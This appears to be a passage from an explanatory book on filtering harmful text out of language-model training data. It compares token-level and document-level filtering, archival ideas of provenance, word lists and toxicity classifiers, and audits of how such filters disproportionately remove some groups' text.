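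Most text filters judge whole documents, and some redact passages. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the language model Beam filtered sexually explicit content out of their corpus and scrubbed sensitive personal information from the text they kept. The smallest unit a filter can judge is the token, the word or piece of a word that a model reads as one unit.

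To see what each level removes, suppose the previous section's paper about a disease-causing organism is 10,000 tokens long. One 200-token paragraph describes a method that could help someone make a weapon, and the other 9,800 tokens are useful microbiology. The journal's website holds 200 papers of this length, and the other 199 are harmless. We can compare the results by precision, the share of removed text that was harmful, and recall, the share of harmful text that the filter removed.

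| What the filter does | Tokens removed | Useful tokens lost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes the website | 2,000,000 | 1,999,800 | 0.01% | 100% |
| Excludes the paper | 10,000 | 9,800 | 2% | 100% |
| Keeps the paper because its overall score is low | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |
| Cuts exactly the paragraph | 200 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Cuts tokens, missing 20 harmful ones and taking 60 harmless ones | 240 | 60 | 75% | 90% |

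A document filter can only remove the whole paper or keep it, and it may well keep it, because 98 percent of the text is ordinary science. The curator could lower the threshold enough to remove the paper, but that would also remove many other papers with only a trace of the subject.

A token filter avoids that choice, but its 90 percent recall may overstate how well it works. Nothing dangerous remains if the 20 tokens it missed are words like "the" and "with," but if they are the temperatures and quantities, the text still contains the details someone would need to follow the recipe.

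### Removing medicine from a model, token by token

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether this finer filtering works. Their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving biology, the most closely related subject. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medicine, but not psychiatry, epidemiology or childcare. They trained all the models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text.

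Billions of tokens are too many to label by hand, so Rathi and Radford used an existing model, Gemma 2, and found about 600 patterns in its internal activity that corresponded to medical subjects. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these patterns. They then extended the mark to neighboring tokens that showed a weaker response, to cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter." Finally, they trained a small classifier to imitate these labels and ran it over the whole corpus.

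They tried two ways of filtering medical tokens. In loss masking, the model still reads the tokens but gets no training signal from predicting them. Removal replaces each token with a placeholder, which also gives no training signal. With masking, a model trained on the invented paper would still read the weapon paragraph before predicting the next one, while with removal it would see 200 placeholders instead.

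Researchers compared token filtering with document filtering by training models of 521 million parameters on corpora from which they had removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. When the two methods reduced a model's grasp of medical text equally, token filtering consistently did less damage to its grasp of biology. The make-up of the corpus helps explain why. The document classifier flagged 18 percent of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical, so document filtering removed about one non-medical token for every medical one. It also missed many medical tokens, because about 40 percent of all documents contained a small share of them, up to a tenth of the document. Only 23 percent of documents contained none, so removing every document with any medical content would have eliminated more than three-quarters of the corpus's documents.

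Small traces of text in the training data can affect what a model learns. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through the English pages it was trained on.

Rathi and Radford expressed the size of the effect as a compute slowdown. They measured a filtered model's loss on medical text (its average error in predicting the next token) and worked out how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is the computation used to train the filtered model divided by that smaller amount. At 1.8 billion parameters, it was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. Both figures rose with model size.

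The 7,000-fold slowdown needs careful interpretation. The largest model had about 30 times the parameters of the smallest and trained on about 30 times the text, so it used roughly 900 times the computation. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore puts the largest filtered model's medical knowledge below that of even the smallest unfiltered model, and the exact multiple probably depends on extending a curve beyond the measured models. The slowdown is also calculated from loss on medical text, which the filter directly affects.

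Other tests gave similar results, however. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with little or no loss in other subjects. When the largest models wrote free-form answers to ordinary health questions, those trained with token filtering were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, or less. Document filtering reduced accuracy less. For example, when asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking named bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, while the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food.

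The advantage of filtering tokens rather than whole documents shrinks if someone can train the finished model further. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical articles, the model trained with token removal needed about nine times as much text to catch up with the unfiltered model as the document-filtered one did. The model trained with token masking needed only twice as much as the document-filtered one. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the comparison using removal on models of up to about a billion parameters and found a ratio of between 1.3 and 2.2, although they did not always filter equal shares of the corpus. They also trained models to get medical text wrong during pretraining. Undoing this took more fine-tuning when they targeted whole documents than when they targeted medical tokens, perhaps because their token labels were noisy, but targeting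 tokens did less harm to the models' ability in biology.

### Recognizing a subject the model never learned

A model that never learned medicine might be unable to recognize and refuse a medical question. Rathi and Radford checked this by fitting a simple classifier to each model's internal activity. Filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered one, and the gap closed as models grew.

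The researchers then trained the largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with masking correctly refused slightly fewer questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model did worst, because it refused ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions.

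Rathi and Radford suggest that the models had learned to separate words they had trained on from words they had not. Because abuse consists largely of ordinary words, this would explain why studies of toxic text have found the opposite, that models trained on less abuse are worse at detecting it.

The same explanation predicts a weakness, which they found. At 61 million parameters, models trained with token filtering were substantially worse at telling neurology from infectious disease than unfiltered and document-filtered models. They did not report this test for larger models. If the result holds at larger sizes, a developer could not rely on a token-filtered model to refuse questions about pathogens while handling questions about migraine differently, because the model could detect that material had been removed but could not reliably tell which subject it covered.

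### What text loses when someone moves it

Archivists would also worry that the missing pages make the remaining ones harder to understand. Following provenance, they keep one creator's records together and apart from everyone else's, and they keep those records in the order the creator gave them, which they call original order. A letter that refuses a pension "for the reasons we discussed" means little if someone has refiled the earlier correspondence under another heading. Museums and laboratories often use provenance to mean the history of a single object or result, but for archivists it includes how all the documents in a body of records relate to each other.

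Some archivists have widened the idea of provenance further. Nesmith, a Canadian, used the example of a fur trader's journal written on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. Its provenance includes the trader and the trading company, but also the Aboriginal communities who wrote on birchbark, the trader's marriage to an Aboriginal woman, the family who kept the journal, and the people who translated and edited it for publication in 1999.

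Documentation of training data usually has a narrower aim. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research project, concentrates on where datasets come from, how they are licensed and who holds the rights to them. This information can help settle a copyright dispute, but a curator cannot learn from it that an insult was a reply to another insult three posts earlier.

Missing context can change what a text means. If the date is missing, a word that was standard in official reports a century ago looks like a modern slur. A joke that members of a group tell about themselves looks the same as mockery from outside if the author is unknown. When a filter deletes only the abuse from a thread, readers can't see what provoked the angry replies that remain.

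Much of this disappears before any filter runs. Software that extracts the main text of a page can drop the byline and date along with the menus. Training then cuts documents into blocks. Rathi and Radford used blocks of 2,048 tokens, so the invented paper would have filled nearly five of them, and the block with the conclusions would not have included the title or abstract. Larger models can process much longer passages at once, but a byline dropped during extraction would still be missing.

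Michelle Caswell, who studies archives at UCLA, objects to this kind of treatment altogether. In *Against Archival Collections as Data*, Caswell (2023) argues that archival content is meaningless without context, because nobody can say what it is evidence of. Archivists supply context by writing about who made the records and why, and this kind of storytelling is always political. Turning collections into data removes this context so that a computer can compare them, and the broad claims that result are less reliable than small claims about particular records. Caswell wants archivists to work more slowly and keep more context.

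Caswell's target was "collections as data," a program in libraries, archives and museums that *Collections as data* (Padilla, 2018) presents as a way to open cultural collections to computational research and teaching. Caswell was not writing about language models, but pretraining is a more extreme case of what she describes, because the model is trained without a catalogue.

The obvious reply is that there is too much to read. Moss, Thomas and Gollins argue in *The Reconfiguration of the Archive as Data to Be Mined* that digital records are now so numerous that archivists will have to mine them as data instead of reading them as texts. Analyzing many records together can also answer questions that no single record could. For the same meeting as Caswell's statement, Geoff Harder, of the University of Alberta's library, described supplying digitized newspapers to researchers who wanted to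 trace how the press had shaped public opinion during the 1918 influenza pandemic.

Still, those newspapers came with markup and descriptive metadata that the library had paid for before anyone proposed the study. Caswell is right that a dataset without such description supports weaker claims about the past, but she does not show that every use of data needs it equally. A historian asking who spread a rumor in 1918 needs the date and the newspaper's name. A model can learn that bacteria divide from text with no named source.

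### When a finer cut protects context

The choice of unit therefore depends on what the curator wants to remove. For dangerous facts, removing smaller pieces of text mostly reduces the archivist's worry about losing context. Excluding the whole paper would also remove its explanation of what the organism does and how doctors treat it. Cutting one paragraph keeps that explanation in its original order, with one gap.

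Abuse is harder because its meaning depends on how the parts of a text relate. Suppose the victim's essay says, "He called me a [slur], and the teacher laughed." If a filter replaces only the slur with a placeholder, as here, a reader can still follow what happened. If it deletes the whole sentence, the next one, "I never went back," is left unexplained. Excluding the whole essay would lose the testimony but would not give the model a distorted version of it.

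It helps to mark where text has been removed. An archivist who withdraws a page commonly leaves a slip in its place, and Rathi and Radford's placeholder does a similar job. Deleting the tokens and closing up the text leaves no sign of the gap and may join two sentences that were not adjacent in the original. Loss masking preserves the original order better than either method because the model still receives the full text. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, however, fine-tuning undid loss masking more easily than it undid removal, so keeping more context meant giving up some protection.

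A filter that judges smaller pieces of text also needs more of the surrounding context to classify each one. The word "virus" could be a medical term or a computer-security term, and Rathi and Radford's classifier needs the words on both sides to distinguish them. Curators who discard the surrounding text early, to save storage or simplify the pipeline, make classification harder.

People can judge whole documents even when a program filters individual tokens. In one test, Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its whole document, trained a token classifier on these crude labels, and used it to filter a corpus. The results were only slightly worse than with token-by-token labels, though the gap widened with model size. Experts could therefore assess a manageable number of documents and let a classifier choose which tokens to remove.

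Curators could adapt macroappraisal to sources by first asking what a site is for, then reading a sample of its pages, and only then deciding what to remove. They might exclude an entire site that exists to spread abuse, but cut only a few paragraphs from a medical journal and judge a general forum thread by thread. Sampling is the step to keep when time is short, because Bailey kept revising hypotheses about government offices after examining the files, and websites' descriptions of themselves are less reliable than those of ministries.

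Coarse decisions are easier for outsiders to check. An auditor can read a list of 500 excluded websites in an afternoon and ask about any that look wrong. Rathi and Radford made a separate decision about each token. Their largest model trained on about 36 billion tokens, at the usual ratio of 20 per parameter, so an auditor could examine only a sample of the decisions.

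## Defining harm and measuring it

Rathi and Radford could label medical tokens because people largely agree on what counts as medicine, but people agree much less on what makes a text harmful. Many curators use a tool that somebody else built and so adopt that person's idea of harm, which may have suited a quite different purpose. One influential filter, for example, began as a list of words that a stock-photo company didn't want its search box to suggest.

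### Lists of words and lists of sites

Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* is a public file that the company uses to filter search suggestions and recommendations. Shutterstock calls the choice of words subjective, and its test is the question "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" This works well enough for a search box, because a customer who types "se" and gets no suggestion can still finish the word. The makers of C4 applied the same list more harshly, using it to delete whole pages.

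*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version built without the list. That version had 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, while C4 had 365 million and 156 billion. The list therefore removed about 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the text. On average, a removed page was more than three times as long as a page that stayed, probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word, whether or not the page is harmful.

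Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the documents excluded by C4's blocklist into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Documents that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to match the list than those that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample that the researchers read, 22 percent of the excluded documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were non-offensive or non-sexual. This is a high rate of false removal, meaning the exclusion of text that the curator's own criteria would have kept, although most of the sample did fit what the makers of C4 wanted to exclude.

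The researchers also estimated each document's dialect, using a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The list removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2 percent in white-aligned English and 7.2 percent in a remaining category. The method may account for some of this gap. The model could have learned to associate a reclaimed slur on the list with African American English, so the same word might cause a page to be both classified as that dialect and removed. I doubt this explains all of the nearly sevenfold difference between African American and white-aligned English.

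African American English made up only 0.07 percent of documents in C4, mainly because the crawl and the other filters had left out nearly all of it. At the reported removal rate, restoring every page the list excluded would have raised its share only to about 0.11 percent.

Dodge and colleagues advised against using block lists to build corpora, partly because hateful writing often contains no listed word. Even so, the survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes lists of toxic words and of unwanted sites as popular filters.

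Word lists differ in what they treat as harmful. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) applied Shutterstock's list and a list of slurs from the HateBase database to pages from Common Crawl. The terms that most often triggered Shutterstock's list were "dick," "sex," "porn," "ass" and "nude." For the HateBase list, they were "slave," "married to," "blacks," "dykes" and "of white." A curator who uses Shutterstock's list mostly removes sexual content, while one who uses the HateBase list targets racism and misogyny but also loses histories of slavery.

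Developers who filter by site list treat harm as a property of the publisher. The makers of RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon language models, semi-automatically compiled a list of unwanted web addresses and left out everything on those sites. For part of its ROOTS corpus, BigScience instead listed sites to include, which language communities named at hackathons. A list of unwanted sites misses harmful text on sites where no one would expect it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) reports one such page, on how to vomit quickly and quietly, from a website called Soundproof Living.

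### Scores and thresholds

A classifier learns what counts as harmful from examples that people have labeled or collected. For years the standard classifier was Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores comments for toxicity. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it and found 29 in which researchers had filtered training data with it.

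Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make people leave a discussion." This definition suits comment moderation, and publishers such as the *New York Times* used Jigsaw's service for that, but a pretraining corpus has no discussion for anyone to leave. It is doubtful that toxic comments drive people away even from forums, since Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. Jigsaw's labelers could also mark a comment as toxic for its rudeness alone or for its likely effect alone, so the classifier learned a looser definition than the published one.

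Dolma used classifiers trained on comments that Jigsaw had released. HateBERT is a version of BERT trained further on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse, so it partly reflects what Reddit's administrators would not tolerate.

These differences affect what a filter removes. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran three classifiers over the same sentences. Perspective flagged 459, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged nearly all of the sentences that Perspective did, but only 36 percent of those that Dolma's classifier did.

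Part of the disagreement comes from the thresholds. Stranisci and Hardmeier removed sentences that scored at least 0.8 on Perspective, as earlier researchers had done. When Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective on web pages, they found that 0.4 worked best, and for HateBERT they settled on 0.05. These scores can't be read as probabilities. Jigsaw normalized Perspective's scores on a dataset that was half toxic. Even if 80 percent of the comments scoring 0.8 in that dataset were toxic, the same score would mean a much lower probability on the web. If only 2 percent of web documents are toxic, one that scores 0.8 has about a 7.5 percent chance of being toxic, because harmless documents outnumber toxic ones 49 to 1 overall.

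Length also causes problems for classifiers. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation didn't mention, so a developer who submitted whole pages got scores for little more than the opening paragraphs. Mendu and colleagues split pages into pieces of 500 characters and used the highest score. This avoids the limit but gives long pages more chances to cross the removal threshold. If one harmless piece in a thousand crosses it by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, a harmless page of 40 pieces has about a 4 percent chance of removal.

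The same threshold can also have different effects over time, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labeled toxic by 49 percent. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on December 31, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to rescore a page to check an old exclusion, although Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million texts so that people can keep studying the tool.

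Outsiders often can't tell which filter, if any, a developer used. Stranisci and Hardmeier searched 55 technical reports on English language models for mentions of filters against harmful text. They found none for ten of the models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.

### Text about a harm and text that does harm

The victim's essay from the earlier example contains the same slur as the thread. Philosophers would say that the people in the thread use the word, while the essayist only mentions it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether classifiers detect this difference. They paired hateful statements with experts' rebuttals, which often repeated a few of the original words. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20 percent of the rebuttals and missed 37 percent of the hateful statements.

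GPT-4 did better, with 9 percent and 20 percent. Mistaking mentions for uses contributed to its remaining errors. On replies to hate and misinformation together, it wrongly flagged 16 percent of those where it had made that mistake and 5 percent of the others. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors. Newer models probably make fewer of them, but a developer with billions of pages to score has good reason to use a much smaller, cheaper model.

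Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft built such a classifier around this distinction. They consider five kinds of harm and divide web pages into three classes. Safe pages have nothing to do with any of these harms. Topical pages discuss a harm, as an encyclopedia article on the history of riots does. Toxic pages are themselves harmful, for example because they promote racial hatred or explain how to buy drugs on the dark web. "Toxic" here covers more than abusive language. Mendu and colleagues want developers to remove toxic pages and keep topical ones.

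They first wrote a long prompt explaining how to apply the three labels, then used it to have GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model, label 3 million pages, a third each from Common Crawl, C4 and the FineWeb corpus. They then trained HarmFormer, a small model that reads up to 1,024 tokens of a page, on about 250,000 of the labeled pages. The table shows what share of the C4 pages GPT-4 Omni labeled as toxic or topical, and how well HarmFormer identified toxic pages in a test.

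| Kind of harm | Toxic pages in C4 | Topical pages in C4 | HarmFormer's precision | HarmFormer's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.3% | 2.8% | 59% | 44% |
| Ideological harm, such as misinformation | 0.5% | 1.6% | 64% | 57% |
| Sexual content | 0.5% | 0.5% | 92% | 88% |
| Illegal activities | 0.7% | 1.2% | 77% | 75% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.4% | 0.7% | 88% | 88% |
| Any of these | 2.1% | 6.8% | 88% | 81% |

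HarmFormer missed more than half of the toxic pages involving hate and violence, a weakness not visible in its overall figures. It did best on sexual content, which usually has a distinctive vocabulary. A hateful speech and a newspaper report of it, by contrast, share most of their words. Mendu and colleagues found that most of the false positives were pages that report a hateful statement or a violent incident without justifying or promoting it. An essay by someone who quotes their abuser is likely to be wrongly flagged for the same reason.

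Even these figures probably overstate HarmFormer's accuracy. The test labels came from the GPT-4 Omni prompt, so the scores measure agreement with another model. When checked against two experienced human judges, the prompt itself had a precision of 87 percent and a recall of 79 percent on a set of 491 pages, only 43 of which were toxic for hate or violence. Mendu and colleagues had also reduced the share of safe pages in the data they used to train and test HarmFormer. On a public set of sentences from OpenAI, HarmFormer's precision fell to 64 percent, with a recall of 84 percent.

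The prevalence figures give some idea of what Shutterstock's list achieved. Toxic sexual pages made up 2.2 percent of the Common Crawl sample but only 0.5 percent of C4. For hate and violence, the share was 0.2 percent in Common Crawl and 0.3 percent in C4. The samples also differ because C4 went through several other filters, but the pattern fits a list designed to keep embarrassing words out of an image search.

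### Why a good filter can remove mostly harmless text

Removing some of the safe pages matters because precision depends on how common harmful text is. Suppose a corpus has one million documents and 2 percent of them are harmful, which is close to the share in C4. Suppose also that a filter catches 81 percent of the harmful documents, which is HarmFormer's overall recall, and wrongly removes 2 percent of the harmless ones (the false-positive rate).

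The filter removes 16,200 of the 20,000 harmful documents and 19,600 of the 980,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of removed documents that are harmful, is therefore 16,200 out of 35,800, or about 45 percent. If the developer had tested the same filter on a set that was half harmful, its precision would have been almost 98 percent.

A stricter threshold improves precision but lowers recall. If the developer tightened the threshold until the filter wrongly removed only 0.5 percent of harmless documents, and recall stayed the same, precision would rise to 77 percent.

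The numbers are worse for hate and violence. A million documents from C4 would include about 3,000 toxic pages of this kind and 28,000 topical ones. With a recall of 44 percent, the filter finds 1,320 of the toxic pages. If it misjudges just 5 percent of the topical pages, it also removes 1,400 of them, and its precision falls below half even if it removes no safe pages. Dangerous technical text, for which Anthropic has compared several classifiers, is probably even rarer.

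False positives tend to look like harmful text, and testimony by victims looks more like it than almost anything else does. The 19,600 harmless documents are therefore not a random 2 percent of the harmless text. If they were, a model would hardly be worse for losing them, and a developer might reasonably accept all this.

Suppose 5,000 of the harmless documents are essays in which people describe abuse they suffered. The table shows three ways the same 19,600 errors could be distributed. The middle row uses the rate at which Perspective flagged replies to hate speech.

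| How the errors fall | Testimonies removed | Other harmless documents removed | Testimonies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all harmless documents | 100 | 19,500 | 4,900 |
| On one testimony in five, and otherwise evenly | 1,000 | 18,600 | 4,000 |
| On every testimony, and otherwise evenly | 5,000 | 14,600 | 0 |

Precision, recall and the false-positive rate are identical in all three rows. A developer who reports only those figures could have removed every testimony in the corpus without anyone noticing. The only way to detect such a loss is to count errors separately for the kinds of text that matter.

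### Whose mentions disappear

Two audits have grouped filtering errors, or at least removals, by the people mentioned in the text. Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 documents each from Common Crawl and used software to find the names of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. They found about 128,000 mentions per sample. For each of seven filters, they counted the mentions in sentences or documents that the filter would remove, then grouped the results by gender and by whether the person came from a Western or a post-colonial background.

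With both word lists and all three toxicity classifiers, a group of women lost the largest share of its mentions. Shutterstock's list removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 3 percent of mentions of post-colonial women, compared with 2.3 percent for Western men and 1.6 percent for post-colonial men. The gap was tiny with Perspective, at 0.13 percent for Western women and 0.11 percent for everyone else.

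Some of this is what the filter was meant to do. The most frequently removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor, which was not among their most common occupations in the samples as a whole. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that removing such text isn't necessarily bad, but point out that it changes which women a corpus mentions. The effect on the overall gender balance is small. By my calculation, women received about 21.5 percent of all mentions before filtering with Shutterstock's list and 21.2 percent afterwards, so nearly all of the imbalance was already in the crawl. The audit also doesn't cover people too obscure for Wikidata, who include most victims of online abuse.

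The other two filters in the audit selected for quality by comparing documents with Wikipedia or with pages that Reddit users had recommended. They removed more mentions of men than of women. They also removed less harmful text than deleting the same number of sentences at random would have. The Wikipedia filter kept 85 percent of all sentences but about 90 percent of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged. The Reddit filter kept 55 percent of all sentences and 69 percent of the flagged ones.

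In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues ran four filters over sentences from Common Crawl that mention a gender or a region of origin: Shutterstock's list, the HateBase list, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT. They also ran three guardrails, which are models that check what users ask a finished language model and what it answers. These came from Meta, the Chinese company Alibaba and an academic project.

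At least one filter flagged 72,659 of the sentences. Among these, Shutterstock's list flagged 77 percent of those that mentioned transgender people and 49 percent of those that mentioned cisgender (not transgender) people. It flagged 61 percent of those that mentioned women and 47 percent of those that mentioned men. All three guardrails also flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The HateBase list flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people, because it contains few words about transgender people.

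These percentages leave out every sentence that no filter flagged, so they are easy to misread. For example, suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and at least one filter flags 100 sentences about group A and 200 about group B. If Shutterstock's list flags 77 of the 100 and 97 of the 200, its rate is 77 percent for A and 48.5 percent for B, yet it removes more sentences about B. The earlier audit counted all mentions of women and found a gap in the same direction, so the result for women is fairly safe. For transgender people, the later audit establishes only that, among sentences flagged by at least one filter, Shutterstock's list and the guardrails are more likely to flag those about transgender people.

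The evidence on regions is weaker. Shutterstock's list flagged 99 percent of the sentences about Central Americans, and Meta's guardrail flagged 96 percent, compared with 26 percent for other regions. But only 9,975 sentences mentioned any region, and the researchers analyzed any region mentioned in at least 50. Because the rates are so close to 100 percent, I suspect that many of the Central American sentences came from a few similar pages, such as advertisements. If so, the rates are poor evidence of how filters treat the region in general.

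Stranisci and colleagues also measured agreement between the systems with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two of the guardrails scored about 0.5 with Shutterstock's list, and Meta's scored about 0.25, while the other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail. The researchers take this as a sign that guardrails depend on the kind of words that block lists contain. The agreement might also arise because the list and the guardrails both detect sexual content, which the guardrails would do even if they assessed the meaning of every sentence.

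The filters also missed a good deal. Each guardrail flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of the 257,210 sentences that had passed all four filters. About two-thirds of the flags from Meta's guardrail concerned privacy or intellectual property, which none of the filters was built to detect. A developer who relied on all four to declare the corpus free of harmful content would not have checked it for private information such as home addresses.

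### Asking what it costs to keep and what it costs to remove

A toxicity score reflects only reasons to remove a text, while the appraisal theories discussed earlier deal mostly with reasons to keep it. Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students, working as interns, to consider both. The students read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove each one. They could also note what harm might follow from keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences that a filter had flagged and 91.3 percent of those that a guardrail had flagged.

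The students' most common reason for keeping a sentence, given for 76 of them, was that it contained practical information. For example, Dolma's classifier had flagged a description of how doctors examine a wart, and one student objected that people with warts would lose health advice. The students wanted to keep 54 sentences for their political viewpoints, 37 because they represented a group, and 16 because they were first-person testimony. When they had concerns about a sentence, they worried most that it treated sex workers as commodities (41 sentences) or encouraged risky behavior (35). They cited hate speech and discrimination for only 14 sentences, although three of the four filters target hateful or abusive language.

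The paired questions did not produce consistent answers. All four filters had passed two advertisements, one for women who perform on webcams and one for escorts in Hyderabad. The students marked the first for removal because it objectified sex workers. They would have kept the second, and one student's reason was that sex workers might feel unrepresented without it. Both reasons apply to both advertisements. Because the reasons are written down, other people can dispute them, which they could not do with only a score such as 0.83.

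This audit doesn't show that 88.5 percent of everything filters remove is harmless, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose a sample with many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. Such sentences are likely to be harder to judge than average, and the sample underrepresents obvious cases, which the students would probably have removed. The two students gave the same answer 85 percent of the time, but their kappa was only 0.46, because two people who usually answer "keep" will often agree by chance. Two people from one university course also can't represent the range of opinion on what is harmful, and the researchers call the exercise a first pass.

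The students also judged single sentences, whereas C4's rule removed whole pages, and a sentence that looks harmless alone may come from a harmful page. The question didn't specify a purpose either, although purpose affects what is worth keeping. A team building a tool to detect trafficking, for example, would want thousands of escort advertisements. A curator who has settled on a purpose could ask the same two questions about a random sample of the documents that the filter removed. This would give an error rate for that filter, which a sample chosen for disagreement cannot provide.

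## Weighing the removal of toxic text against a model's grasp of harm

Many archivists would object even to a filter that removed only text everyone agreed was hateful, because archives keep hateful records on purpose. But archivists developed their reasons with human readers in mind, and a model may imitate the text it is trained on. Several groups of researchers have measured how toxic text affects a model, and their results only partly support the archivists.

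### Why archives keep hateful records

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from its own training data, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The postcard shows two of the three Black victims still hanging. According to the caption, such postcards were popular souvenirs in the United States.

The postcard is evidence of more wrongdoing than a court file could establish. A file might prove that a mob killed three men. The card also proves that people printed and bought pictures of the killing, so they can hardly have been ashamed of it. Destroying the card would protect the reputation of everyone involved.

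People also need examples of hatred to recognize it or answer it. A teacher who knows only that racist propaganda existed can't show a class how it persuaded people. A moderator who has never seen an old slur in use may miss it when it comes back.

The argument from evidence has little force for a training corpus, since the original page survives and no historian would use a model to prove what happened in Duluth. The argument from recognition applies better, since developers want models that can moderate a forum, reply to a hateful post or decline to write one. But it assumes that readers can study hatred without adopting it. This isn't always true of people, as the success of propaganda shows. The assumption is riskier for a model because pretraining rewards it for predicting abusive text.

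Keeping hateful text in the training data therefore makes sense only if it improves the model's ability to recognize such text more than it increases the model's tendency to imitate it, or if later training can suppress the imitation without weakening the recognition.

### What toxicity filters cost in recognition

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured both effects in models of 1.5 billion parameters. They used Perspective to score the toxicity of every document in a version of C4 built without its block list. For each of five thresholds, they removed the documents that scored above it and pretrained a model on the rest. For comparison, they trained one model on a corpus without its least toxic documents and another on a corpus filtered with C4's block list.

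To test detection, they trained each model a little further on labeled examples and checked how well it separated toxic texts from harmless ones. The hardest examples came from DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. To test imitation, they gave each model the openings of web texts, generated 25 continuations of each, and used Perspective to measure how often at least one of them was toxic.

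| What the filter removed | Data kept | Average change in detection | Score on the hardest hate speech | Toxic continuations of harmless openings | Average change in toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic documents | 92% | +1.4% | 85.7 | 49.6% | +15.6% |
| Nothing | 100% | – | 84.2 | 41.8% | – |
| Documents above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | 83.9 | 40.3% | −9.0% |
| Documents above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | 82.8 | 34.8% | −23.8% |
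| Documents above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | 81.9 | 30.0% | −35.0% |
| Documents above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | 75.6 | 19.8% | −52.1% |
| Documents with a listed word | 79% | −1.8% | 81.8 | 31.8% | −25.6% |

The detection score is the percent chance that a model ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one, so a score of 50 is no better than guessing. On the hardest hate speech, the unfiltered model ranked about 16 in 100 pairs wrong, compared with about 24 for the most heavily filtered model.

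Filtering at a threshold of 0.5 reduced toxic generation by about a third and toxicity detection by less than 2 percent. Detection suffered badly only at the strictest threshold, and mostly on DynaHate. The same filter lowered detection by less than one point on Toxigen, a set of subtler statements about minorities, so the measured loss depends a great deal on the test. The block list did worse than the classifier, since it harmed detection as much as the 0.5 threshold did and reduced toxic generation by less.

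Some of the loss may come from having less text to learn from, because the strictest filter removed almost two-fifths of the data. But the model trained without the least toxic documents also had less text than the unfiltered one, and it detected toxicity best on every test, so the amount of text can't explain both results. Chance may explain the smallest differences, since training was too expensive for Longpre and colleagues to do more than one run per corpus. A more serious problem is that they used Perspective both to filter the training data and to measure the toxicity of what the models wrote, so a model could have learned a kind of hatred that Perspective misses and still have been rated non-toxic.

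Models also learn toxic language from sources that few curators would think to filter. In a separate experiment, Longpre and colleagues removed the books that make up about 7 percent of The Pile. Toxic generation fell by 6.2 percent and toxicity detection by 1.3 percent. Books had scored as the most toxic part of the corpus and among the highest in quality, probably because novels contain both strong language and well-edited sentences.

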